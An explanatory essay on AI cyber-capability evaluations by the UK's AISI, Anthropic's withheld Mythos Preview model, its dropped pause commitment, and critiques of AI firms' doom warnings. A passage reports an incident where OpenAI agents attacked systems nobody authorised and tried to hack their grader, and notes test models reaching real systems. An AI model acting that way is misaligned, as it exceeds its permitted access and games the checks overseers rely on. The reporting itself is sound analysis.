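The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, tests advanced models but does not sell them. It published its first results within a week of Anthropic's announcement. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73 percent of expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. Each exercise tests a single skill, but a real attack on a company requires many steps in the right order. AISI therefore also uses cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to take over from beginning to end.

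| Reported | Model | Simulated network | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| By May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Newer Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Newer Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
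| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones is a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for its predecessor, Opus 4.6, which was a clear improvement but not a change in kind. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. The test network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

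Anthropic's lead was short. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 percent of AISI's expert tasks, against 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview in the same comparison. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three, but the difference is meaningless with so few runs. If Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release, at least one competitor had soon trained a model that might also be. This weakens any suggestion that the danger was unique to Anthropic's model and supports Anthropic's prediction that the ability would spread.

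In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that this version finished The Last Ones twice as often as the first version and became the first model to finish Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system.

Experts disagreed about how surprising this was. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic and OpenAI helped to found, wrote that capabilities "remain on trend." The British government called Mythos and GPT-5.5 a "step-change," though it cautioned in DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) that artificial test environments give a limited understanding of the real world. AISI estimated in November 2025 that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and shortened the estimate to 4.7 months in February. That raises a year's growth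 from nearly threefold to almost sixfold. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that both models substantially exceeded even the faster rate, and that this might be a new trend or a single jump.

Cheaper models were already useful to both attackers and defenders. Carlini and colleagues ran several models on about 1,000 open-source projects and graded the worst crash each could cause. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about as well as the more expensive Opus 4.6, and each caused more than 200 crashes, nearly all of them mild. Mythos Preview caused 595 mild crashes and took full control of ten up-to-date programs, which neither of the other two did. The researchers also reported that Opus 4.6 had found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked. Anyone could buy Opus 4.6, so in April a company could search its own software for flaws without an invitation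 from Anthropic to use Mythos Preview.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to restrict. In 2025 they lagged behind the best commercial models by six to ten months on cyber tasks. AISI later found a narrower gap, but warned that this did not predict whether open-weight models would match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made.

On December 1, AISI published the results of a much harder test in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The test simulated a company with stronger security than The Last Ones and, unlike that range, no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps. Both Astra models beat it in every completed run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours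 and $168 of computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed and tested their own hypotheses and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its ranges before.

OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off during these tests, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer can do. Again, no security team was on watch, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, reached a more moderate verdict on GPT-6 Astra. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that it did not succeed against fully hardened targets and passed only about half of the tests of avoiding detection. AISI and Irregular may simply mean different things by a hardened target.

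AISI has not yet published results for Anthropic's models on Zero Energy, so its December findings provide little evidence about the model Anthropic withheld in April. They do confirm Anthropic's forecast of how AI would develop.

### What attackers did

Tests show what a model can do for an attacker who has it, but evidence of what attackers actually did was slower to appear. According to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), software makers were issuing fixes at a record rate in September, but there had been no comparable rise in attacks. Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) still expected AI to favor attackers for the time being, because automated defenses were not ready.

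On November 24, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were using software written for legitimate security testing, together with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper, more thorough and more persistent, but the NCSC found that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. A forgotten key or an unprotected connection that might once have gone unnoticed for years could now be found in minutes. So far, the attacks had been noisy and therefore easy to detect, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

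Anthropic had warned in April that AI could make attacks "much more frequent and destructive." The British evidence supports the claim about frequency. It gives less support to what made the announcement so alarming, the prospect of attackers with a stock of undiscovered flaws in operating systems and browsers. Attacks can become more frequent without new flaws if attackers try known methods on more targets.

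It is hard to tell whether withholding Mythos Preview made the difference. Attackers may have used old weaknesses because they couldn't get the best models, or because the old weaknesses worked well enough. The restriction could not have prevented the attacks that occurred, because open models were enough to carry them out. The NCSC's assessment grew more serious within a week. On the day AISI published the Zero Energy results, the NCSC issued *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

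### How the April claims have aged

Two of Anthropic's claims have held up well. AISI confirmed that the model was unusually capable, and other companies built models as good or better within months.

Some claims in Anthropic's announcement were stronger than the evidence for them. It stated as fact that the model had found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities, but Carlini and colleagues wrote on the same day that they were "unable to state with certainty" that the flaws were that severe, and the number depended on extrapolating from 198 reviewed reports. One of the three flaws that Anthropic chose for the announcement was a 16-year-old error in FFmpeg that the researchers did not consider critical and thought would be hard to exploit. The 181 Firefox exploits worked against a test version of part of the browser, without the barrier that protects a real user's computer from an attacker.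 The researchers disclosed all of this, but in a long technical post that probably had far fewer readers than the announcement.

The claim about surpassing nearly all humans is also less well supported than it sounds. AISI estimates how long its ranges would take a person, but none of the results above comes from directly comparing the models with a representative group of security professionals.

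Other claims could not be checked in April. Anthropic could not responsibly describe unfixed flaws, so for some of them it published a hash, a short code computed from a document. Anyone who later receives the document can recompute the code and confirm that Anthropic had that exact document in April. The hash does not show what the document contains, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that it could be empty. They promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw, which meant August 20 for flaws reported on launch day. The hashes cover only a handful of findings and cannot confirm the total.

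### Finding flaws and fixing them

Anthropic argued that early access would let defenders get ahead of attackers. But finding a flaw protects nobody until a person has confirmed it, a developer has repaired it and users have installed the repair. In April, Anthropic had made a lot of progress in finding flaws but little in the later steps. Maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1 percent of the potential vulnerabilities.

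This was partly deliberate, because Anthropic had people check reports before sending them to avoid overwhelming maintainers. Still, it shows that people had too little time to confirm and repair flaws, and a better tool for finding flaws doesn't solve that. Mythos Preview could also help write repairs, but somebody has to make sure a repair doesn't break the program.

By autumn, patching had sped up. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, said the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of that operating system, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month, and that large technology companies were fixing hundreds in one update. Horne credited AI with helping to find and fix flaws faster than ever. This is good evidence that AI-assisted repair works at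 scale, but it doesn't show how much Project Glasswing contributed, since by then defenders could use several strong models.

The organizations that Anthropic protected first were mostly large and wealthy. This made sense because their software runs on so many of the world's computers that one repair by Apple or Microsoft reaches far more people than one by a small firm. Anthropic also let open-source maintainers apply for access. Hospitals and schools, which it named as victims of cyberattacks, had to wait for their suppliers to repair the software they use.

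Delaying a security update has become more dangerous. Attackers can learn from a published repair where the flaw was, and Mythos Preview could turn such information into a working exploit without human help. Suppose a hospital needs 30 days to test an update on its scanners before installing it. The hospital is exposed for nine days if an attacker needs three weeks to work out the exploit, and for 29 days if a model does it in one day. A wave of repairs can therefore protect organizations that update quickly while temporarily putting slower ones at greater risk.

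The project also does little about the weaknesses that the NCSC saw attackers use. Fixing a flaw in OpenBSD does not help a company that has left a password where anyone can find it. Participants could also use the model to test their own networks, but Anthropic mostly did not invite the organizations that neglect basic security.

AI developers also create some risk themselves. Martin reported in September that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached real systems during security tests over the summer, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. A full account of whether Mythos Preview made the world safer would have to include such accidents and the pressure that each company's progress puts on its competitors.

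### Early access as a precaution and a sales advantage

Security researchers who find a flaw have long told the software's maker privately and allowed time for a repair, often 90 days, before publishing the details. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, gives defenders a head start. If everyone learned of the flaw at once, attackers could use it immediately, while the maker would still have to write, test and distribute the repair. Anthropic applied the same reasoning to Claude Mythos Preview, which finds thousands of flaws, and the reasoning still holds at that scale.

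But telling a company about one flaw only lets it fix that flaw, while early access to Mythos Preview gave companies a powerful general model that their competitors could not buy. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks could study the new attacks before smaller security firms did, and JPMorganChase could examine its systems before other banks could examine theirs. Anthropic gained well-known customers, whose favorable reports it printed in the announcement. It also gained discussions with US officials in which it was offering help as well as looking for business.

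The demand may also last. Willison (2026) relays an argument by the writer Drew Breunig, who noticed in AISI's April report that Mythos Preview kept getting further as AISI let it use more tokens. If that continues, Breunig argues, defenders must spend more on finding flaws than attackers spend on exploiting them. AISI stopped at 100 million tokens per attempt, which would cost between $2,500 and $12,500 at Anthropic's list prices, depending on the share that was output. A large bank could easily afford this, but a volunteer who maintains a widely used program could not pay it for long. The company that sells the tokens profits as attackers and defenders both improve, even if it never sells to an attacker.

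An independent body could keep the head start and reduce the conflict of interest by choosing who gets access, using published criteria, and counting the repairs. Anthropic suggested in April that such a body might eventually be the ideal home for this work. On October 6, Anthropic replaced the original arrangement with a program of three access tiers that covers its newer models. Glasswing members moved into a tier called Specialized Access, and security teams apply to Anthropic to join the program.

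## Companies founded on safety, and whether their warnings are a sales pitch

With Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered to protect people from a danger that its own model had helped create. Its founders had already applied similar reasoning to AI as a whole, arguing that people who fear advanced AI should build it themselves, because others will build it anyway and a careful developer can make the others more careful. In that argument, the remedy is the company itself. Investors have put billions of dollars into companies that make some version of this argument, and in autumn 2026 critics and defenders publicly disputed whether the companies' warnings were a sales pitch.

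### Why a worried person might build it

The fullest statement of the argument comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It has roughly four steps:

1. Many companies and governments can build powerful AI, so one company's refusal would not prevent it.
2. The size of the danger depends on how carefully developers train, test and restrain their models.
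3. A careful company can invent safer methods and demonstrate that a business can afford them.
4. Rivals will copy those methods to avoid losing employees, customers and public trust.

Amodei concludes that Anthropic can make the total risk from AI lower than it would be without the company. He calls the fourth step a "Race to the Top" and gives hiring as an example. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few people have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

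A cautious founder could instead run a laboratory that studies safety and lets others build the AI systems. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why the company rejected that option. Some of the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. People would also need convincing evidence if such systems turned out to be very dangerous, and Anthropic expected to get it only from large models. The company did show some restraint at first. It trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in spring 2022 but kept it for research, so OpenAI reached the public first, with ChatGPT that November.

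The best evidence that rivals copy good practices is the spread of safety frameworks, in which developers publish rules for the safeguards they will apply when a model has certain abilities. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, counts eleven companies that have followed Anthropic and notes that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union built on the idea.

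Amodei admits to a "real tension" in the strategy. A leading company has more influence over its rivals' safety practices, but it also speeds up the whole field. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without the careful company, its rivals would reach dangerous AI in ten years, with a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. The company's example leads them to adopt safeguards that cut the chance to 15 percent, but its competition also makes them hurry, and each year of safety research lost adds two percentage points. The company then lowers the overall risk to 17 percent if dangerous AI arrives one year sooner, but raises it to 21 percent if it arrives three years sooner. Nobody has measured either effect, so people who agree about the danger can reasonably disagree about whether Anthropic should exist.

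The argument can also justify founding one company after another. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they feared leaving advanced AI to Google, which had bought DeepMind. Amodei and others then left OpenAI to found Anthropic, Musk founded xAI to compete with OpenAI, and OpenAI's former chief scientist started a fourth company. Each founder could sincerely believe that the existing developers were too careless, but together they increased the number of companies racing to build advanced AI.

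### Safe Superintelligence and LawZero

That fourth company is Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI). Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and helped remove Sam Altman as its chief executive for a few days in 2023, started SSI in 2024. He planned to release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, so that customers and quarterly results would not distract the researchers. He also believes the usual method of improving language models is nearing its limits, and is looking for a different one.

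In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia took what *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) called a substantial stake in SSI, a laboratory with no product. Nvidia reportedly invested $5 billion, and SSI's valuation had reached about $32 billion, according to *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. SSI expected the deal to give it ten times as much computing power within a year. A month later, *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (Globes, 2026) reported that the company had raised $7 billion in total and that a first product might be close.

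Outsiders can at least test Anthropic's models, but the public could judge SSI only by its name, its plan and its founder's reputation. Nvidia's investment reportedly gave it rare access to SSI's confidential research. That investment is still poor evidence of safety, because Nvidia can profit if SSI's method is merely powerful, or if SSI just keeps buying chips. SSI had relied mainly on Google's chips, and 余 points out that the deal moved a prominent laboratory onto Nvidia's.

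Without a product, SSI is under less pressure because it has no customers to lose by waiting, but it also can't learn from how people use one. Anthropic's researchers argue that people find and fix safety problems by working repeatedly on real systems. If they are right, SSI's first serious test in ordinary use could come with the most dangerous system it has built. SSI could answer that releasing a series of stronger and stronger models drives the race. The two companies disagree about this basic question of safety, and both have raised billions from investors.

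LawZero is a useful comparison because it has no shareholders. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, for his work on deep learning, launched it as a nonprofit in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors. His warning resembles Amodei's and Sutskever's, and his remedy is also an AI system, which he calls Scientist AI. It would estimate how likely statements are to be true, without pursuing goals of its own, and could be used to block risky actions by AI agents. For example, if an agent that maintains a hospital's computers proposed deleting old backups, Scientist AI might estimate a 4 percent chance that this would destroy patient records. If the hospital had set the limit at 1 percent, Scientist AI would block the deletion.

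LawZero has no shareholders, so a share price can't explain Bengio's alarm. He does need donors, and those who fear a catastrophe may prefer applicants who describe one vividly, but that incentive is much weaker than a stake in a company worth billions. The guard may still not work, because training it to judge plans made by very capable agents may take far more computing power than LawZero can afford. It launched with less than half a percent of what SSI has raised. People who share a fear of AI can propose very different responses, and investors mostly fund the ones that involve building a superintelligence.

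### What became of the promise to pause

In *Core views*, Anthropic said it planned to commit to developing models beyond a certain level of ability only if it could meet safety standards. The Responsible Scaling Policy turned this into if-then rules. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would need stronger safeguards against misuse and theft. The company described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if it had to.

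On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which no longer contained that commitment. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- **Unclear tests.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. A laboratory trial that might have settled the matter took so long that more powerful models were available by the end.
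- **Politics.** Governments had moved slowly on AI safety, and attention had shifted to competitiveness and growth.
- **Cost.** The strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company. The research organization RAND had described the highest level of protection against theft by governments as "currently not possible."

These reasons reflected a collective action problem. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive who told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

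Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still contains some promises to delay, but they depend on what competitors do:

| Situation | Anthropic's promise in version 3.0 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead with a highly capable model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, as long as it keeps a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models have strong safeguards | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
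| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Competitors are close behind and some have weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

Anthropic did not list the last situation, but it follows from the other three and looks most like the present race. The bar for a "highly capable" model is also very high, because the model must be able to fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that affect international security. Anthropic has revised the policy four times since, most recently in July (versions listed in Anthropic 2026).

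Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy also omitted earlier references to cyber operations, which the company had been assessing but had never made a formal category. Six weeks later, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's skill at attacking software. The company's most visible act of restraint that spring therefore concerned a danger for which its new policy set no threshold. This is some evidence that Anthropic can be cautious without a rule, but without one it could also choose not to act next time.

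How much Anthropic gave up in February depends on how firm the old promise was. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast." But he said Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy. The 2023 version allowed looser restrictions in an "extreme emergency," such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. A later version broadened the exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The exception was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for letting people believe the promise was binding.

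Williams and Freund at first reacted negatively when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but they came to see the change more favorably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the old rule gave the company a reason to avoid admitting that a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised regular reports on the overall risk from its models. Williams and Freund prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would break. Their main worry is that Anthropic is now more likely to release models that pose unacceptable risks. They add that a report admitting to such a risk while defending the release would not provoke the same reaction as a pause. Anthropic also does most of the evaluation of its own work.

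Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers for the 2026 AI Safety Index concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts," according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The institute campaigns against catastrophic AI risk, and several of the reviewers share its concerns, but anyone can check this finding by comparing old and new versions of the policies.

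OpenAI had moved ten months before Anthropic, in April 2025, when it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Semafor reports that Google DeepMind's chief executive had also suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. Each company can truthfully point to the others to justify a retreat. But if the Race to the Top works because a careful company's promises encourage rivals to make their own, then weakening those promises can encourage rivals to weaken theirs.

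### "We must pace the frontier"

Seven months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic called for the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been speeding up the development of its successors since about the summer. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

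Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with governments' help where the law made this difficult. Finally, democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step. That step makes its work easier to inspect but does not slow it down. In November he added an outline for legislation that included "speed limits" on AI that improves itself.

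Altman and Musk both responded favorably. Karpf (2026) was more skeptical. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asked why Anthropic should help to set the pace. He noted that the company was winning the race, had just had two profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public on talk of a $30 trillion market.

A simple calculation gives his question some force. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead of a rival and a new rule halves everyone's speed. The rival now needs a year to cover the same ground, so Anthropic's lead has doubled. If the rule restrains only the most advanced models, the rival can keep moving at full speed until it catches up, and Anthropic loses the most. One way to judge whether a proposed speed limit protects the public or the leader is therefore to look at whom it slows. Amodei wrote that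 a coordinated slowdown would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage." Keeping that advantage makes developers more likely to agree to a slowdown, but it is also what a leader would want.

On November 19 Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* that the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion by the end of the day. Its executives now answer to many more shareholders, who can sell if a cautious decision disappoints them.

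An early test came 11 days later. According to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), Anthropic postponed its newest model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorized hacking, and Amodei said he might extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January." *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the delay as a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

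The delay counts in Anthropic's favor, because no competitor had to agree to it first and it gave rivals six weeks to win customers. It is still a small sacrifice for a company of that size. It also applies to release, not to training, so it does not by itself stop a developer from using the finished model to help build the next one, which was the first danger Amodei named in September.

### Three theories of motive

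The dispute over these warnings grew after September 8, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic after four months. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He said, "This is not a marketing stunt." Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that his warning drew 142 million views on X within about a day and a half. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and did not resign, agreed that AI could kill humanity and put the chance within ten years above 10 percent.

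Skeptics offered three main theories of what the industry gains from such statements.

Some critics argue that warnings of AI catastrophe advertise the technology's power. Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that the warnings imply an AI able to wipe out civilization can also handle work emails. He thinks investors will pay trillion-dollar prices only for the most powerful technology in history. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, similarly holds that stories of rogue AI win press coverage and impress investors. Richard Seymour calls the industry's warnings "criti-hype" in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026).

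Serazio's own research suggests a limit to this theory. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of empowerment and efficiency, with AI organizing book clubs and writing children's fan letters. Companies evidently prefer to sell convenience when they pay to reach ordinary customers. Axios reported in September that AI companies were "in full panic" because the public already disliked their technology. Fear may work better on investors, and the success of Anthropic's share offering is consistent with that. But Anthropic also had fast-growing products and recent profits, so it is unclear how much the warnings contributed.

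Serazio writes that the warnings are part of the sales pitch whether or not anyone intends it, and that a risk can be real while talk of it sells shares. Seymour likewise doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. This version of the theory is about the effect of the warnings, so evidence that the speakers are sincere doesn't count against it.

**Fear distracts from present harms.** Marx argues that the greater threat is the environmental damage AI companies cause now, and Seymour argues that a fantasy of extinction draws attention away from harm already under way. Extinction warnings are a distraction only if hearing them makes people care less about problems like data centers or lost jobs, which researchers have begun to test in experiments. In September the two concerns seemed to reinforce each other. Axios reported that the public was already angry about jobs, deepfakes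 and power bills, and that politicians then added extinction to the list.

Warnings of catastrophe may help AI companies win favorable regulation. If only a few large companies seem fit to handle a dangerous product, governments may exclude everybody else. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends rules to its own advantage. People can test this theory against the rules that companies propose. A limit on the speed of AI development would support the theory if it preserved the leader's advantage. Anthropic's February policy recommended trying to spare smaller developers unnecessary paperwork, which is evidence against the theory.

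In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Newport attacks the warnings on moral grounds. He imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He argues that AI companies must stop building and try to stop everyone else if they believe their warnings, and that if they don't, they are frightening millions of people for money.

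Amodei tries to escape this dilemma by arguing that the danger is real but that stopping would leave the technology to less careful people. The comparison with Ford is weak here, because a driver can avoid a rival's dangerous truck by not buying it, while a rival's AI could harm people who have never used it. Newport is still right that the excuse is convenient. Even a careless company can use it, and it becomes more persuasive with every competitor that does. Newport also asks companies to act like makers of ordinary consumer products and simply state that they do not intend to cause a catastrophe. Doing so would reduce the public's anxiety without reducing the danger, if there is one.

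Seymour also disputes the danger itself. He argues that a language model has no more goals than a thermostat does, and that alarmists mistake a regular pattern in its output for a cause. This is a better objection than a theory of motive, because it could show that a sincere warning is false. But it does not quite succeed. A thermostat with a faulty sensor can overheat a house without having a goal, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident attacked real systems, whatever was going on inside them. Harm of that kind requires only that the pattern in the output continue as models become more capable.

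### Alexander's reply

Alexander (2026) answered in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that all the stories about corporate motives are "clearly false" because experts outside the companies are just as worried, the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and a plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb."

For the first, he relies mainly on a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues. They questioned 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would wipe out humanity or severely and permanently disempower it. Seventy-two percent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

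The survey question covers losing control of the future as well as dying out, and worried researchers may be more likely to answer it. About 15 percent of the people whom Grace and colleagues invited took part in the previous edition, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and the share who gave at least 10 percent ranged from 38 to 51 percent depending on the question. People who are good at building AI are also not necessarily good at predicting its effects on civilization. But even the lower figure means hundreds of researchers considered a catastrophe plausible. Most had no AI company to promote, though academics can also benefit when their field seems important.

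Alexander also cites people who gave something up. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger and put the chance that AI destroys humanity between 10 and 50 percent. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, risking $2 million in shares. Such acts are costly signals, meaning that a person would lose a lot by faking them. Alexander notes that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. If owning an AI company made people predict doom, we would expect LeCun to predict it too.

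In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball is skeptical of the appeal to expertise. He complains that journalists assume the people who make the technology know best, and that the industry has set the terms of the debate for years. The survey is only a partial answer to this, because academics who study AI read the same papers as people in the companies and often come from the same graduate programs. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached the same conclusion separately. But it is still evidence, and Ball would need some other reason to think their shared view is wrong.

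Alexander's second argument draws on the founders' history. Amodei debated the dangers of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, when he did not work in technology. A 62-page record of the conversation survives. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he told a podcast that he feared an arms race and hoped that AI companies could cooperate. He hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body modeled on NATO. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company would raise more money.

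This is strong evidence that Amodei did not invent the danger, or even the idea of a coordinated slowdown, to sell shares in 2026, but it does not show why his version of the idea became so powerful. Investors may have made it powerful by choosing which sincere people to fund. Suppose twelve founders in 2015 were equally frightened of AI. Six decided that nobody should build it and campaigned against it, three studied safety on small models, and three decided to build the most advanced AI as carefully as they could. If investors put billions of dollars into the last group, then ten years later every chief executive who warned about AI would be sincere and would also believe that the solution was to build it.

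This selection could continue inside a company. Employees who come to think the work is indefensible leave, as Coxon did, and those who stay are more likely to find the company's reasoning convincing. Early sincerity is therefore much better evidence that AI is dangerous than that the company is the remedy. The survey has the same limit, because researchers who fear extinction may also think Anthropic and SSI should not exist.

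The companies' incentive to sell a remedy does not make their warnings false, but it is a reason to look for evidence from people who don't share it. Hinton, Bengio and the surveyed academics provide some evidence of the danger. But most of the argument that safety-minded companies make the world safer by joining the AI race still comes from the companies themselves.

### What the warnings have cost

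Alexander's third argument, that a plot would be foolish, depends on how much warnings harm the people who give them. By December 2026 the harms included two lawsuits with opposing aims.

On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit supply, and Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow exemption to allow talks about safety.

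On November 12 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division for the opposite reason. They object that the companies have not stopped, whereas the first group of plaintiffs objects that the companies want to slow down. The nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to use California's laws against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models. They cited the leaders' own statements that the technology could threaten humanity, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. Either suit could be expensive for the companies even if it fails, and in both their lawyers have to explain away their own executives' statements.

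On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* places the episode in a broader pattern of government control over releases. The order came two months after Anthropic had warned that Mythos Preview could endanger national security. The warnings may have made the order easier to justify, but there is no good evidence that they caused it. The Commerce Department's own testing institute had access to Mythos Preview that spring, so officials could have assessed the danger without relying on Anthropic's publicity.

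The political downside for AI companies is clearer. In the two days after Coxon resigned, according to Axios, Senator Chris Murphy accused AI companies of racing to build "a death machine," and Representative Ted Lieu renewed his campaign for a way to shut AI systems down. Senator Ted Cruz, who usually stresses the need to beat China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening." Senator Bernie Sanders, who had already proposed to ban superintelligence, invited his colleagues to a briefing. A company that wanted only mild rules to keep out small competitors would have little reason to encourage demands like these.

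These costs make a deliberate plot less plausible, particularly one to win easy regulation. They don't rule it out, because executives may have expected the warnings to cost less than they did, and $81 billion from a share offering would cover very large legal bills. The costs are even weaker evidence against the more modest theory that sincere warnings happen to attract investors.

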